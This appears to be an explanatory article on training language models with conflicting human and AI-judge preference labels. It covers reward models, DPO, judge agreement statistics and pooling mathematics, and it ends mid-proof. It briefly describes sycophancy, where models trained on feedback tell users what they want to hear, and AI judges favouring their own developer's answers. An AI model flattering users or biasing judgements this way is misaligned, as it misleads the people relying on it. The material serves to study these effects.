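# Training a Model on Human and AI Feedback That Conflict: Averaging, Cancellation and Switching

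## How human and AI feedback enter training

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large corpus of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. A shorter round of training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers. Much of the rest uses judgements by people or other language models about which of the model's answers is better.

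Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30 and a machine-made one costs one or two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. Many developers therefore use both sources. People and AI judges often disagree, and the model's behaviour then depends on the mathematics of training and on the point at which the two kinds of feedback are combined.

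### From a label to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt somebody judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The label records only that preference, not whether the newer name or the cautious tone was the reason for it.

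To learn from many such labels, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so the labels can only be used to estimate differences between scores.

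A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Suppose 100 labels cover one pair and 70 of them favour a. The best-fitting score for a is then higher than the other score by log(70/30), about 0.85. If the labels split evenly, the two scores are equal. The formula does not depend on who did the labelling. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes the standard pipeline this way, with one Bradley–Terry model for all annotations, whether they come from people or language models.

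A reward model only scores. To change behaviour, developers use reinforcement learning: the policy, meaning the language model in training, produces answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

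π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For any two answers a and b, the odds of a over b under the new policy equal the odds under the reference policy times exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The new policy depends strongly on β. Suppose the lead is 0.85, as in the 70–30 split, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. With β = 1, the new policy gives a and b in the ratio 7 to 3, the same ratio as in the labels. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 7/3 to the tenth power, or roughly 4,800 to 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

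Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy so that the score of an answer equals β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the scores of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, which leaves a Bradley–Terry loss written directly in the policy's probabilities. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

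### How an AI judge produces labels

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to do the labeller's job. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early version. The judge received a conversation, a written principle and two answers marked (A) and (B), then completed the words "The answer is:". The probabilities it assigned to the two options became a soft label, which can be 0.65 instead of a plain win. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one of them, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

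In a variant, the judge reasoned step by step before it chose, which drove its probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40 and 60 per cent and got better behaviour. Clamping also partly determines how much weight AI labels carry against human ones. Under Bradley–Terry, a 60 per cent label corresponds to a score lead of only 0.41, even if the judge's original probability was close to 100 per cent, whereas a label recording an outright win sets no upper limit on the lead.

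A developer can also ask a judge model which answer is better without giving it written principles, in which case the standard comes from the judge's own training. Either way, a judge can change its verdict when asked again or when the answers swap places. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B, an openly available model, vote 32 times on each pair with the order shuffled, and kept the majority verdict. On average, 91.9 per cent of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness and 88.1 per cent for summaries. These figures measure only stability, so a judge with a fixed bias, such as one towards longer answers, could still score very well.

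### Four places where the sources meet

The simplest way to combine human and AI judgements is to put all the labels into one dataset. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers label helpfulness and an AI judge label harmlessness. They then trained a single preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, which made up 57 per cent of the total. The preference model's score served as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found this one more harmless than an assistant trained on human labels for both qualities, and not much less helpful.

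The AI labels beat the human ones, but Bai and colleagues suspect that a change in Anthropic's instructions to workers explains part of the result. Anthropic had collected the older human labels by asking workers simply for the more harmless answer, and the workers had often rewarded canned refusals. For the final comparison, it told workers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over one that dodges. Too much training on the AI labels also made the model answer hostile prompts with boilerplate reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

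Anthropic kept the division of labour in its follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), with a model of 175 billion parameters. Current practice is harder to establish because most large developers disclose little about their training data, but NVIDIA is more open about its Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained the reward model on two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and part of a set from the Arena website, plus a blend of synthetic safety data. This is much the same split as in 2022, with human data covering general quality and synthetic data covering safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same blend. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) pools 82,000 pairs. NVIDIA made some of them by having a strong model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and counting that answer as the worse one, so the label follows from how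 the pair was made.

NVIDIA's reward model is itself a large language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. It is therefore an AI judge, but one trained largely to match human scores. The newest report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), continues this approach with newly collected preference data, and averages scores across several rubrics where its predecessor used one overall score. The name of a training stage doesn't always show where its feedback comes from. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback that uses an existing reward model and no new human labels.

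Pooling human and AI feedback does not automatically give the best of both. Banerjee and colleagues spent a fixed $13,000 on mixtures of human and synthetic data and trained three small open models on them. A human helpfulness example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so even a budget that is 90 per cent human buys some 14 synthetic examples for each human one. They therefore tested only mixtures that gave 95 to 99 per cent of the budget to human data. Almost every mixture did worse than the better single source. For summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the mixtures won between 52 and 56 per cent of comparisons with a reference summary, against 59 per cent for human data alone and 72 per cent for synthetic data alone. The study is a rare comparison of real human data with real AI data. However, the two sources labelled different prompts and different answers, an AI judge did the scoring,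 and each mixture was compared with the best of several single-source runs. The study also does not show which source prevails when the two disagree about a particular example.

A developer can instead keep the sources separate and add their rewards during reinforcement learning. With one reward from people and another from an AI judge, the exact solution becomes the reference probability times exp(r_people/β) times exp(r_judge/β), so an answer that either source scores very badly becomes rare. *Nemotron 3 Nano* adds rewards this way, but with a length rule in place of a second judge. The model generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores each on a scale of roughly 1 to 5. The training code then adds a bonus of up to half a point for relatively short reasoning and another of up to half a point for a short final answer. A shorter answer can therefore receive a higher total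 reward even if its quality score is 0.4 lower. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 per cent without a loss of accuracy.

Human and AI feedback can also be combined in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers without using scores. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, an assistant already trained on human labels to be helpful answered hostile prompts, then criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, repeating these two steps four times. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate pretrained model on about 731,000 of these revisions and about 271,000 of the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary prompts, before training this second model with reinforcement learning. A model wrote all the example answers, so human judgement entered indirectly, through the assistant's earlier training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a related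 method that places generated reasoning about why a request may be unsafe before the example answer. Supervised fine-tuning can also use preference labels. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred answer from each pair and then ran DPO on the same pairs, so each label influenced the model twice.

The remaining option is to train on the sources one after another. *Nemotron 3 Nano* goes from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then to human-preference training, then back to the checkable tasks, some of which are checked by an AI judge. Order matters because a later stage can erode what the model learned in earlier ones. NVIDIA found that training on one kind of task at a time often damaged performance on the others beyond recovery. In *Rufus-Air*, scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse when the preference stage drew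 its prompts from HelpSteer3. Both cases concern lost skills, and they don't show whether a disposition learned from one feedback source erodes in the same way.

### Same pair, or different prompts

Two sources of feedback can prefer different answers from the same pair. Banerjee and colleagues had two people and an AI judge compare the same 50 pairs for each task. This judge was not the one that labelled their training data. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the two people on 72 and 76 per cent of pairs, and the people agreed with each other on 80 per cent. On summaries, the judge agreed with them on 78 and 66 per cent, and they agreed with each other on 60 per cent. Fifty pairs and two annotators, both of whom co-wrote the paper, are not enough to settle how large the gap between human and AI judgments is, but the results show that people disagree with each other about as much as with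 the judge.

Constitutional AI avoids this kind of conflict by design. Bai and colleagues note in a footnote that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but chose not to because they wanted to show that the method works without human labels for harm. Their labels conflict instead between kinds of prompt. They favour doing what the user asks on ordinary requests and declining with an explanation on hostile ones. A reward model can fit both sets of labels if it can distinguish the two kinds of request.

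Two sets of labels can produce opposite rankings of the same answers, even if they cover different pairs of answers, when what a model learns from each set generalizes beyond its own prompts. Bai and colleagues measured this with a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model. As the assistant repeatedly revised its answers to hostile prompts, the harmlessness model scored the revisions higher and the helpfulness model scored them lower. Both models had learned only from human labels, so the evidence concerns two human objectives rather than human and AI feedback.

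### Five things the trained model may do

A user might say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye, and ask what else can be seen from there. People might reward an answer that plays along, while an AI judge rewards one that corrects the claim. This example has some basis in research. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the faults that earlier research has linked to training on human feedback. In the paper's own analysis of 1,500 people's wishes for AI, however, 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, so people may reward answers that differ from what they ask for.

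If half of the pooled labels favour each answer, the two answers get equal fitted rewards and the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. In DPO, this *cancellation* happens because the labels push the policy equally in opposite directions. The trained model therefore keeps any preference the reference model had, so if the reference model played along eight times in ten, the trained model will too.

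At 70 labels to 30 with β = 0.1, the model plays along practically always. That is *dominance*, where the model follows one source almost entirely on the points in dispute. A modest lead and a weak penalty are enough for it. (The sum is this simple only for a single pair; across many answers a pooled reward model ranks them much as a Borda count would, by their average share of comparisons won.)

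With β = 1 and an evenly split reference model, the same labels produce an *output mixture*. A user who sends the same prompt ten times gets about seven answers that agree with them and three that correct them. Supervised fine-tuning produces a mixture more directly, since a model that perfectly fits example answers in a 70–30 ratio will reproduce that ratio. Rafailov and colleagues describe the problem in their introduction, where they say that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people hold but should not assert it in half of its answers. A tester who sees a mixture also needs to know the reference model's rates, because if the reference model was undecided and the feedback cancelled out, the outputs would look exactly the same.

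*Intermediate behaviour* means that each single answer lies between the two demands. For example, the model might reply that many people say so, though accounts differ. This requires the hedge to earn a higher combined reward than either extreme. Suppose people give 2 points for agreement and 0 for correction, the judge does the reverse, and each gives the hedge 1.2. The hedge totals 2.4 against 2 for either extreme, and with β = 0.1 its odds against each of them rise about 55-fold. If each source gives it only 0.8, its odds fall by the same factor and the model returns to giving one extreme or the other. On a plain matter of fact, both sources may well score a vague answer low.

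In *context-dependent behaviour*, the model agrees with users in some settings and corrects them in others. This can arise without any contradiction in the data, for example if people labelled mostly friendly chats and the AI judge labelled mostly homework questions. Users sometimes want this behaviour. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers alone cannot show. But pooled labels don't include their source, so the model can only use cues in the prompt, such as a warm tone or a mention of an exam, which may not be the ones the developer intended.

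## Measuring how far people and an AI judge disagree

A developer can measure how much human and AI feedback conflict before training on either. The developer has the AI judge and several people label the same sample of pairs of answers, then counts how often they disagree and on which kinds of answer. This comparison doesn't measure what a model would learn from the labels.

### Running the check

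The sample should come from the same prompts and models as the training data, because agreement varies widely between tasks. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three people and 50 to 100 examples for deciding whether a judge can replace a human labeller. Finding out where people and the judge disagree takes more examples, because agreement has to be estimated separately for each subgroup. An agreement rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points either way with 100 pairs in a subgroup, and about four points with 500.

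The judge should see every pair in both orders, since some judges favour an answer for its position. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, gave 27,734 pairs in shuffled order to three commercial models. GPT-5.1 chose the second answer 53 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61 per cent, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. If a verdict changes when the answers are swapped, the developer can count the pair as a tie or average the judge's scores from both orders.

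Asking the judge the same question several times in a fixed order shows how much of the disagreement comes from its own inconsistency. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tests two locally run judges on 300 answers for self-consistency and agreement with people. Its nine human raters agreed closely (mean correlation 0.967), so variation among people is unlikely to explain a large gap between them and a judge.

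### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label. Two people who toss coins will agree on about half the pairs, so 50 per cent can mean no real agreement at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers used each label as often as they actually did but ignored the pair of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. When the order of the answers is random, p_e is about 50 per cent, so 70 per cent agreement gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4.

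Kappa can mislead when one label dominates. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. They agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.067, because people who mark almost everything "correct" would agree almost as often by chance. Reporting both kappa and the raw agreement rate is safer.

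A judge's rate of agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other, because preference data has no answer key. A judge that agrees with people 70 per cent of the time is doing well if two people agree 70 per cent of the time, and badly if they agree 90 per cent of the time. A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each pair has one better answer and people miss it independently and equally often. If two people agree on 75 per cent of pairs, each must be right about 85 per cent of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them on about 85 per cent. Comparing the judge with a majority vote raises its figure further. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56 per cent of the time, while the judge matched the human majority 72 per cent of the time.

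Calderon and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They set aside one person at a time and check, on each example, whether the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does. The judge passes if, with a small allowance for being cheaper, it does significantly better than at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt.

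This test needs the same people to label every example, which is rare in crowdsourced preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws several human labels for each example, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that disagreement within the group rises by no more than about 10 per cent. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when kappa-type agreement among people is below 0.2, because there is then little shared judgement for a model to match.

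### An average that hides a pattern

A judge can look acceptable on all these measures and still disagree with people in a way that a model will learn during training. In an invented sample of 1,000 pairs, the judge agrees with the human label on 70 per cent (kappa 0.4), while two people agree with each other on 75 per cent (kappa 0.5). The judge therefore looks only slightly worse than a second person.

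The judge agrees with the human label on 80 per cent of the 500 pairs whose answers are similar in length, but on only 60 per cent of the other 500, whose answers differ more in length. In that second group, the judge chose the longer answer in 160 of the 200 disagreements. If length played no part, that number would be about 100, give or take 14.

The same counts also give the size of the bias. When the judge and the person agree, they choose the longer answer equally often, so the difference comes entirely from the 200 disagreements. The judge chose the longer answer in 160 of these and the person in 40. That is 120 more times for the judge, or 24 percentage points across the 500 pairs. This disagreement is systematic, so collecting more labels from the same judge will not average it out.

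The developer should split the agreement among people in the same way. If two people agree on 75 per cent of pairs in both halves, the judge agrees with a person more often than a second person does when the answers are similar in length, and far less often when they differ. If people agree on only 60 per cent of the pairs that differ in length, the judge agrees with them on those pairs about as often as they agree with each other, but it still prefers longer answers.

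The split doesn't show which source is right, because a longer answer may be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also designed to be the better one in 99.3 per cent of the original comparisons, and people preferred the better output 66.9 per cent of the time. The researchers later reversed the difference in length and had annotators judge pairs again. This still could not isolate a bias towards length, because shortening or padding an answer can also change its substance.

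### Agreement by kind of task

Agreement also varies by task, which an overall average can hide. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used gpt-3.5-turbo as a judge, showing it each pair in both orders, and had people check 500 random pairs from each main category, leaving out ties. The judge's labels were right for 59 per cent of pairs overall, but for 78 per cent on open questions, 56 per cent on mathematics and 48 per cent on multiple-choice questions, which is about chance. On problems with a correct answer, the judge tended to reward detail and style instead of correctness. Its accuracy rose to 80 per cent on mathematics and 82 per cent on multiple choice when it was given reference answers and told to check the final result first.

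Li and colleagues also trained models on the labels, which few studies of agreement do. After training on the uncorrected labels, people preferred the model's answers more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 per cent. With the corrected labels and some extra safety data, that share rose by 2.1 per cent. Current models are much better at mathematics than gpt-3.5-turbo, so its accuracy figures are out of date.

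Several studies report how much people agree with each other and with an AI judge. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers and a judge marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams on 200 rubric items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether responses showed a particular fault. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compares a judge's assessments of machine-written survey papers with those of experts. In *NormasTCU* (2026), four people and three models, each model using two prompts, graded the relevance of search results in Portuguese.

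| Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Marking exams (*BLUEX v2*) | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| Spotting faults in responses (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Judging survey papers (*DeepSurvey*) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Grading search results (*NormasTCU*) | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 |

AI judges come close to people on two of these tasks and fall clearly short on the others. The samples are small, and the search study uses a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Most of the tasks also involve grading single answers instead of choosing between two.

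In the search study, the AI judges agreed with each other at kappas of 0.63 to 0.91. If people and AI judges shared one standard and differed only through independent random errors, agreement between the two groups would fall between the agreement among people and the agreement among judges. It was lower than both, which suggests that people and judges disagree systematically. A majority vote among several AI judges would not remove that disagreement.

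Wedgwood and colleagues found that, on preferences between open-ended answers, the three judges agreed with people on 68 to 70.5 per cent of pairs and with one another on about 82 per cent. Random disagreement alone could explain this gap if two people agreed only about 62 per cent of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed, so we can't tell from these averages whether it does.

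Their result for academic and legal advice from Reddit is more extreme. GPT-5.1 agreed with users on only about 30 per cent of pairs. Random errors cannot push agreement well below 50 per cent, so either the model and the users favoured opposite qualities or the labels were reversed in the data. A developer who gets such a result should rule out reversed labels first.

### What AI judges favour

Shuffling the order of the answers turns a judge's position bias into random disagreement, because each answer is equally likely to land in the favoured position. Biases toward length or style can't be randomised this way, because they depend on the answers themselves. On the academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal replies, while Reddit users tended to prefer short, informal ones.

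Judges may also favour their own style. GPT-5.1 preferred answers from models made by OpenAI, its own developer, at a rate 12 percentage points higher than people did. Some of this gap may come from how the answers handled harmful or inappropriate requests, which differed in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not. On such requests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both about six points less favourable than people to answers that complied. Rubrics don't remove bias. The judge in *BLUEX v2* erred mostly by giving credit where people gave none.

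People also have preferences about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, the answers people chose were only about three words longer on average than those they rejected. The conflict comes from the difference between people's preference for length and the AI judge's, so the developer has to measure both.

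### Describing the labels in words

Splitting by length finds a bias only if someone already suspects it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search for patterns without choosing them in advance. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder breaks these differences down into 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 further pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

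Movva and colleagues applied this to seven preference datasets and found that some contained opposite preferences. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 percentage points. A developer who pools the two datasets is training on conflicting preferences from different groups of people, even before adding an AI judge's labels.

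Movva and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns such a pattern. When trained on the LMArena labels, the model chose the right answer in only 8.9 per cent of safety tests, while guessing would have been right in 25 per cent. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2 per cent, and the model's other abilities did not get worse. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to write principles that explain the labels. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

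Wedgwood and colleagues extend the method to AI judges. Because people and judges labelled the same pairs, the researchers can compare the effect of each feature on both. They found a difference that a developer would be unlikely to think of testing for: all three judges were more likely to prefer an answer if it emphasized concrete structures and measurable processes rather than flexibility and uncertainty, while people were less likely to prefer it.

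The descriptions cover only part of what drives the verdicts. Of the 32 features, 18 could be described reliably. The features predicted the judges' choices with scores of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while methods with less readable features reached 0.81 to 0.84. Both studies exclude questions that have a correct answer, so they would miss a judge that is bad at mathematics. They also hold length constant, so they would miss the bias in the invented example unless the analyst removed that control.

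Other researchers use descriptions to change what a model learns. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looks for concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers before training begins. Applying this to Dolci, an open preference dataset, the researchers found that a model trained on it became easier to trick into unsafe answers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) shows people the preferences a model has inferred from their choices and lets them correct the list. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, the corrections improved predictions of later choices. Language-model answers were harder to describe, with the named dimensions capturing 6 per cent of the variation between them, against 14 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, films and wines.

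### Alignment Dimension Conflict

Agreement statistics need two sources to label the same pairs. *Hummer* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures conflict without that overlap, by testing whether training a reward model on one part of a dataset damages what it has learned from the rest. The measure is called Alignment Dimension Conflict, and each "dimension" is a quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, with its own training and test pairs.

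The researchers first train one reward model on the whole dataset and measure its accuracy on each dimension. They then make one copy of the model per dimension and train each copy further on that dimension alone. For each copy, they measure how far accuracy has fallen on every other dimension, counting any improvement as zero. They square the falls, average them within each copy, and then average across copies. Squaring makes one large fall count for more than several small ones with the same total.

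Anthropic's HH dataset, with two dimensions, scored 85.0. UltraFeedback, with four, scored 67.2, and the researchers' own Hummer dataset, with six, scored 9.0. If accuracy is in percentage points, as these values suggest, the square root of each score gives a typical fall in accuracy, which is about nine points for Anthropic's data and three for Hummer. The conflict also affected safety. The reward model trained on Anthropic's data preferred an unsafe answer in 46.2 per cent of tests using prompts designed to elicit harm. Further training on helpfulness raised this to 52.4 per cent, and further training on harmlessness lowered it to 23.7 per cent.

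Hummer scores low partly because GPT-4 chose the dimensions to limit conflict and assigned each pair to the dimension where its two answers differed most. The measure also can't distinguish conflict from ordinary forgetting, and it depends on how long the extra training lasts.

A developer could apply Jiang and colleagues' method to people and an AI judge, which they did not compare, by treating each source as a dimension. Suppose training on the human labels lowers the pooled reward model's accuracy on the judge's labels by 6 points, and training on the judge's labels lowers its accuracy on the human labels by 10 points. The score is the mean of the squared drops, (36 + 100)/2 = 68. To allow for forgetting, the developer could run the same calculation on two random halves of the human labels.

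### When people disagree for good reasons

All these measures treat agreement among people as a sign of quality, but people may disagree because they want different things, not because some of them made a mistake. Movva and colleagues found that most annotators in one dataset preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but they estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. A judge that always prefers lists would agree well with the group overall while always choosing the format that this minority likes less.

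Omar and colleagues' test measures whether a judge preserves what labellers have in common. They acknowledge that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. Where the data records each labeller's group, they propose running the test separately within each one. This only helps if the developer knows which groups matter, and many datasets don't even identify individual labellers.

Asking people to label some pairs again after a delay can help separate labelling mistakes from real differences in preference. If people repeat their own choices 95 per cent of the time but agree with each other only 75 per cent of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between them. Datasets such as MultiPref keep several people's labels for each pair, which preserves the variation that a majority vote discards. Distributional preference learning represents this variation by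 giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the invented example, the developer should check who labelled the 160 pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer. If most of those labels came from a few people who nearly always prefer short answers, the judge may disagree with that group rather than with people in general.

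## Predicting what a reward model learns from pooled labels

A developer who has measured how often people and an AI judge prefer each answer can use a short calculation to predict the scores that a reward model will learn from their pooled labels. With two answers, the prediction is a weighted average. With three or more, it also depends on which answers the labellers compared, and an answer that most of them rank second can get the highest score.

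### Two answers

Take one prompt with two answers, a and b. People supply a share α of the labels on this pair, and the AI judge supplies the rest. People prefer a with probability p_H, and the judge prefers it with probability p_A. The share of pooled labels that favour a is then

p = α·p_H + (1 − α)·p_A

The reward model predicts some probability q that a wins. Training chooses the q that minimises the average loss, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). The slope of this loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals p. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show the same for any number of labellers: the best fit to a pair is the average of their individual probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap is the log-odds of p:

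r(a) − r(b) = log(p / (1 − p))

In the Great Wall example, let a be the answer that plays along and b the one that corrects the claim. People favour playing along 80 per cent of the time and the judge 30 per cent of the time. If each source supplies half the labels, p is 0.55 and the gap is only 0.20. The labels cancel when p is exactly 0.5, which happens at

α = (0.5 − p_A) / (p_H − p_A) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

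This cancellation point is below one half because people lean 30 points away from an even split, while the judge leans only 20. If both sources lean the same way, no mixture of their labels cancels. α is the share of human labels on this pair, or on pairs like it, which can differ a lot from the share in the whole dataset.

Pooling averages the two sources' probabilities, not the scores each source would have produced alone. Human labels alone would give a gap of 1.39 and AI labels alone a gap of −0.85. Those gaps average 0.27, while pooling gives 0.20. The difference grows when one source is nearly unanimous. If people favoured a 99 per cent of the time, their own gap would be 4.60 and the average of the two gaps 1.87, but pooled labels would still give only 0.60, because each label counts once and the last few percentage points of agreement add little to the pooled probability.

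Soft labels also change the cancellation point. If the judge gives a soft label of 0.3 and the developer clamps it to 0.4, as Bai and colleagues did in Constitutional AI, the cancellation point falls to 0.25. People then need to supply only a quarter of the labels to cancel the judge's preference.

### The same cancellation in DPO

The same weighted average governs DPO. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write out how one label moves the policy's parameters, as a step towards defending against attackers who reverse labels. Let z be β times the change, since the start of training, in the log-odds of a over b. A label for a pushes the parameters by β(1 − σ(z)) in a direction v that makes a more likely relative to b. A label for b pushes them by βσ(z) in the opposite direction. If a share p of the labels favour a, the average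 push is

β · (p − σ(z)) · v

Training starts with z = 0, where σ(z) is one half. When p is also one half, the average push is zero from the first step and the policy stays at the reference model. When p is 0.55, the push continues until σ(z) reaches 0.55, so z settles at 0.20, the same gap the reward model learned.

Yang and colleagues work with a simplified class of policies in which v never changes. In a neural network v changes during training, but both labels on a pair share the same v at any moment, so the cancellation still holds, though only on average. A batch with six labels for a and four for b moves the model a little, and labels on other prompts can move the same parameters.

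### Averaged scores, lopsided behaviour

The trained model's predicted log-odds between two answers are the reference model's log-odds plus the score gap divided by β. The table applies this formula to the Great Wall example, assuming a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

| Human share of labels | Pooled labels for playing along | Score gap | Policy plays along, β = 1 | Policy plays along, β = 0.1 |
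|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

With β = 0.1, the model rarely plays along when the human share is 30 per cent and nearly always does when it is 50 per cent. In their survey of this kind of theory, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that policy training can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model. If the reference model played along one time in ten, the gap of 0.20 at β = 0.1 would raise that to about 45 per cent, and a tester might mistake the result for a balanced compromise.

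Low β also makes exact cancellation fragile. Suppose the true split is even but the developer has only 100 labels. The fitted gap then has a standard error of 0.2, so typical sampling error can leave the policy at 12 or 88 per cent. With 10,000 labels, typical sampling error would leave it between 45 and 55 per cent.

Some developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, treating disagreement as noise. A reliable 55 per cent majority then becomes a unanimous label, so the score gap grows until something else in training limits it, and the majority's preference dominates even at β = 1.

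### Three or more answers

Real prompts have many possible answers, and a reward model must give each of them one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what those scores will be when the labels depend on information missing from the reward model's input, which it calls *hidden context*. The labeller's identity is one example, so pooled human and AI labels have hidden context.

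They prove that the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, comparisons that cover all pairs equally often, a source that doesn't depend on which pair is being labelled, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It allows a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

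Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case without the penalty:

1. At the best fit, changing any one answer's score must not reduce the loss. Setting that derivative to zero shows that, for each answer, the win rate the model predicts, averaged over all opponents, equals the actual average win rate, which is the Borda count.
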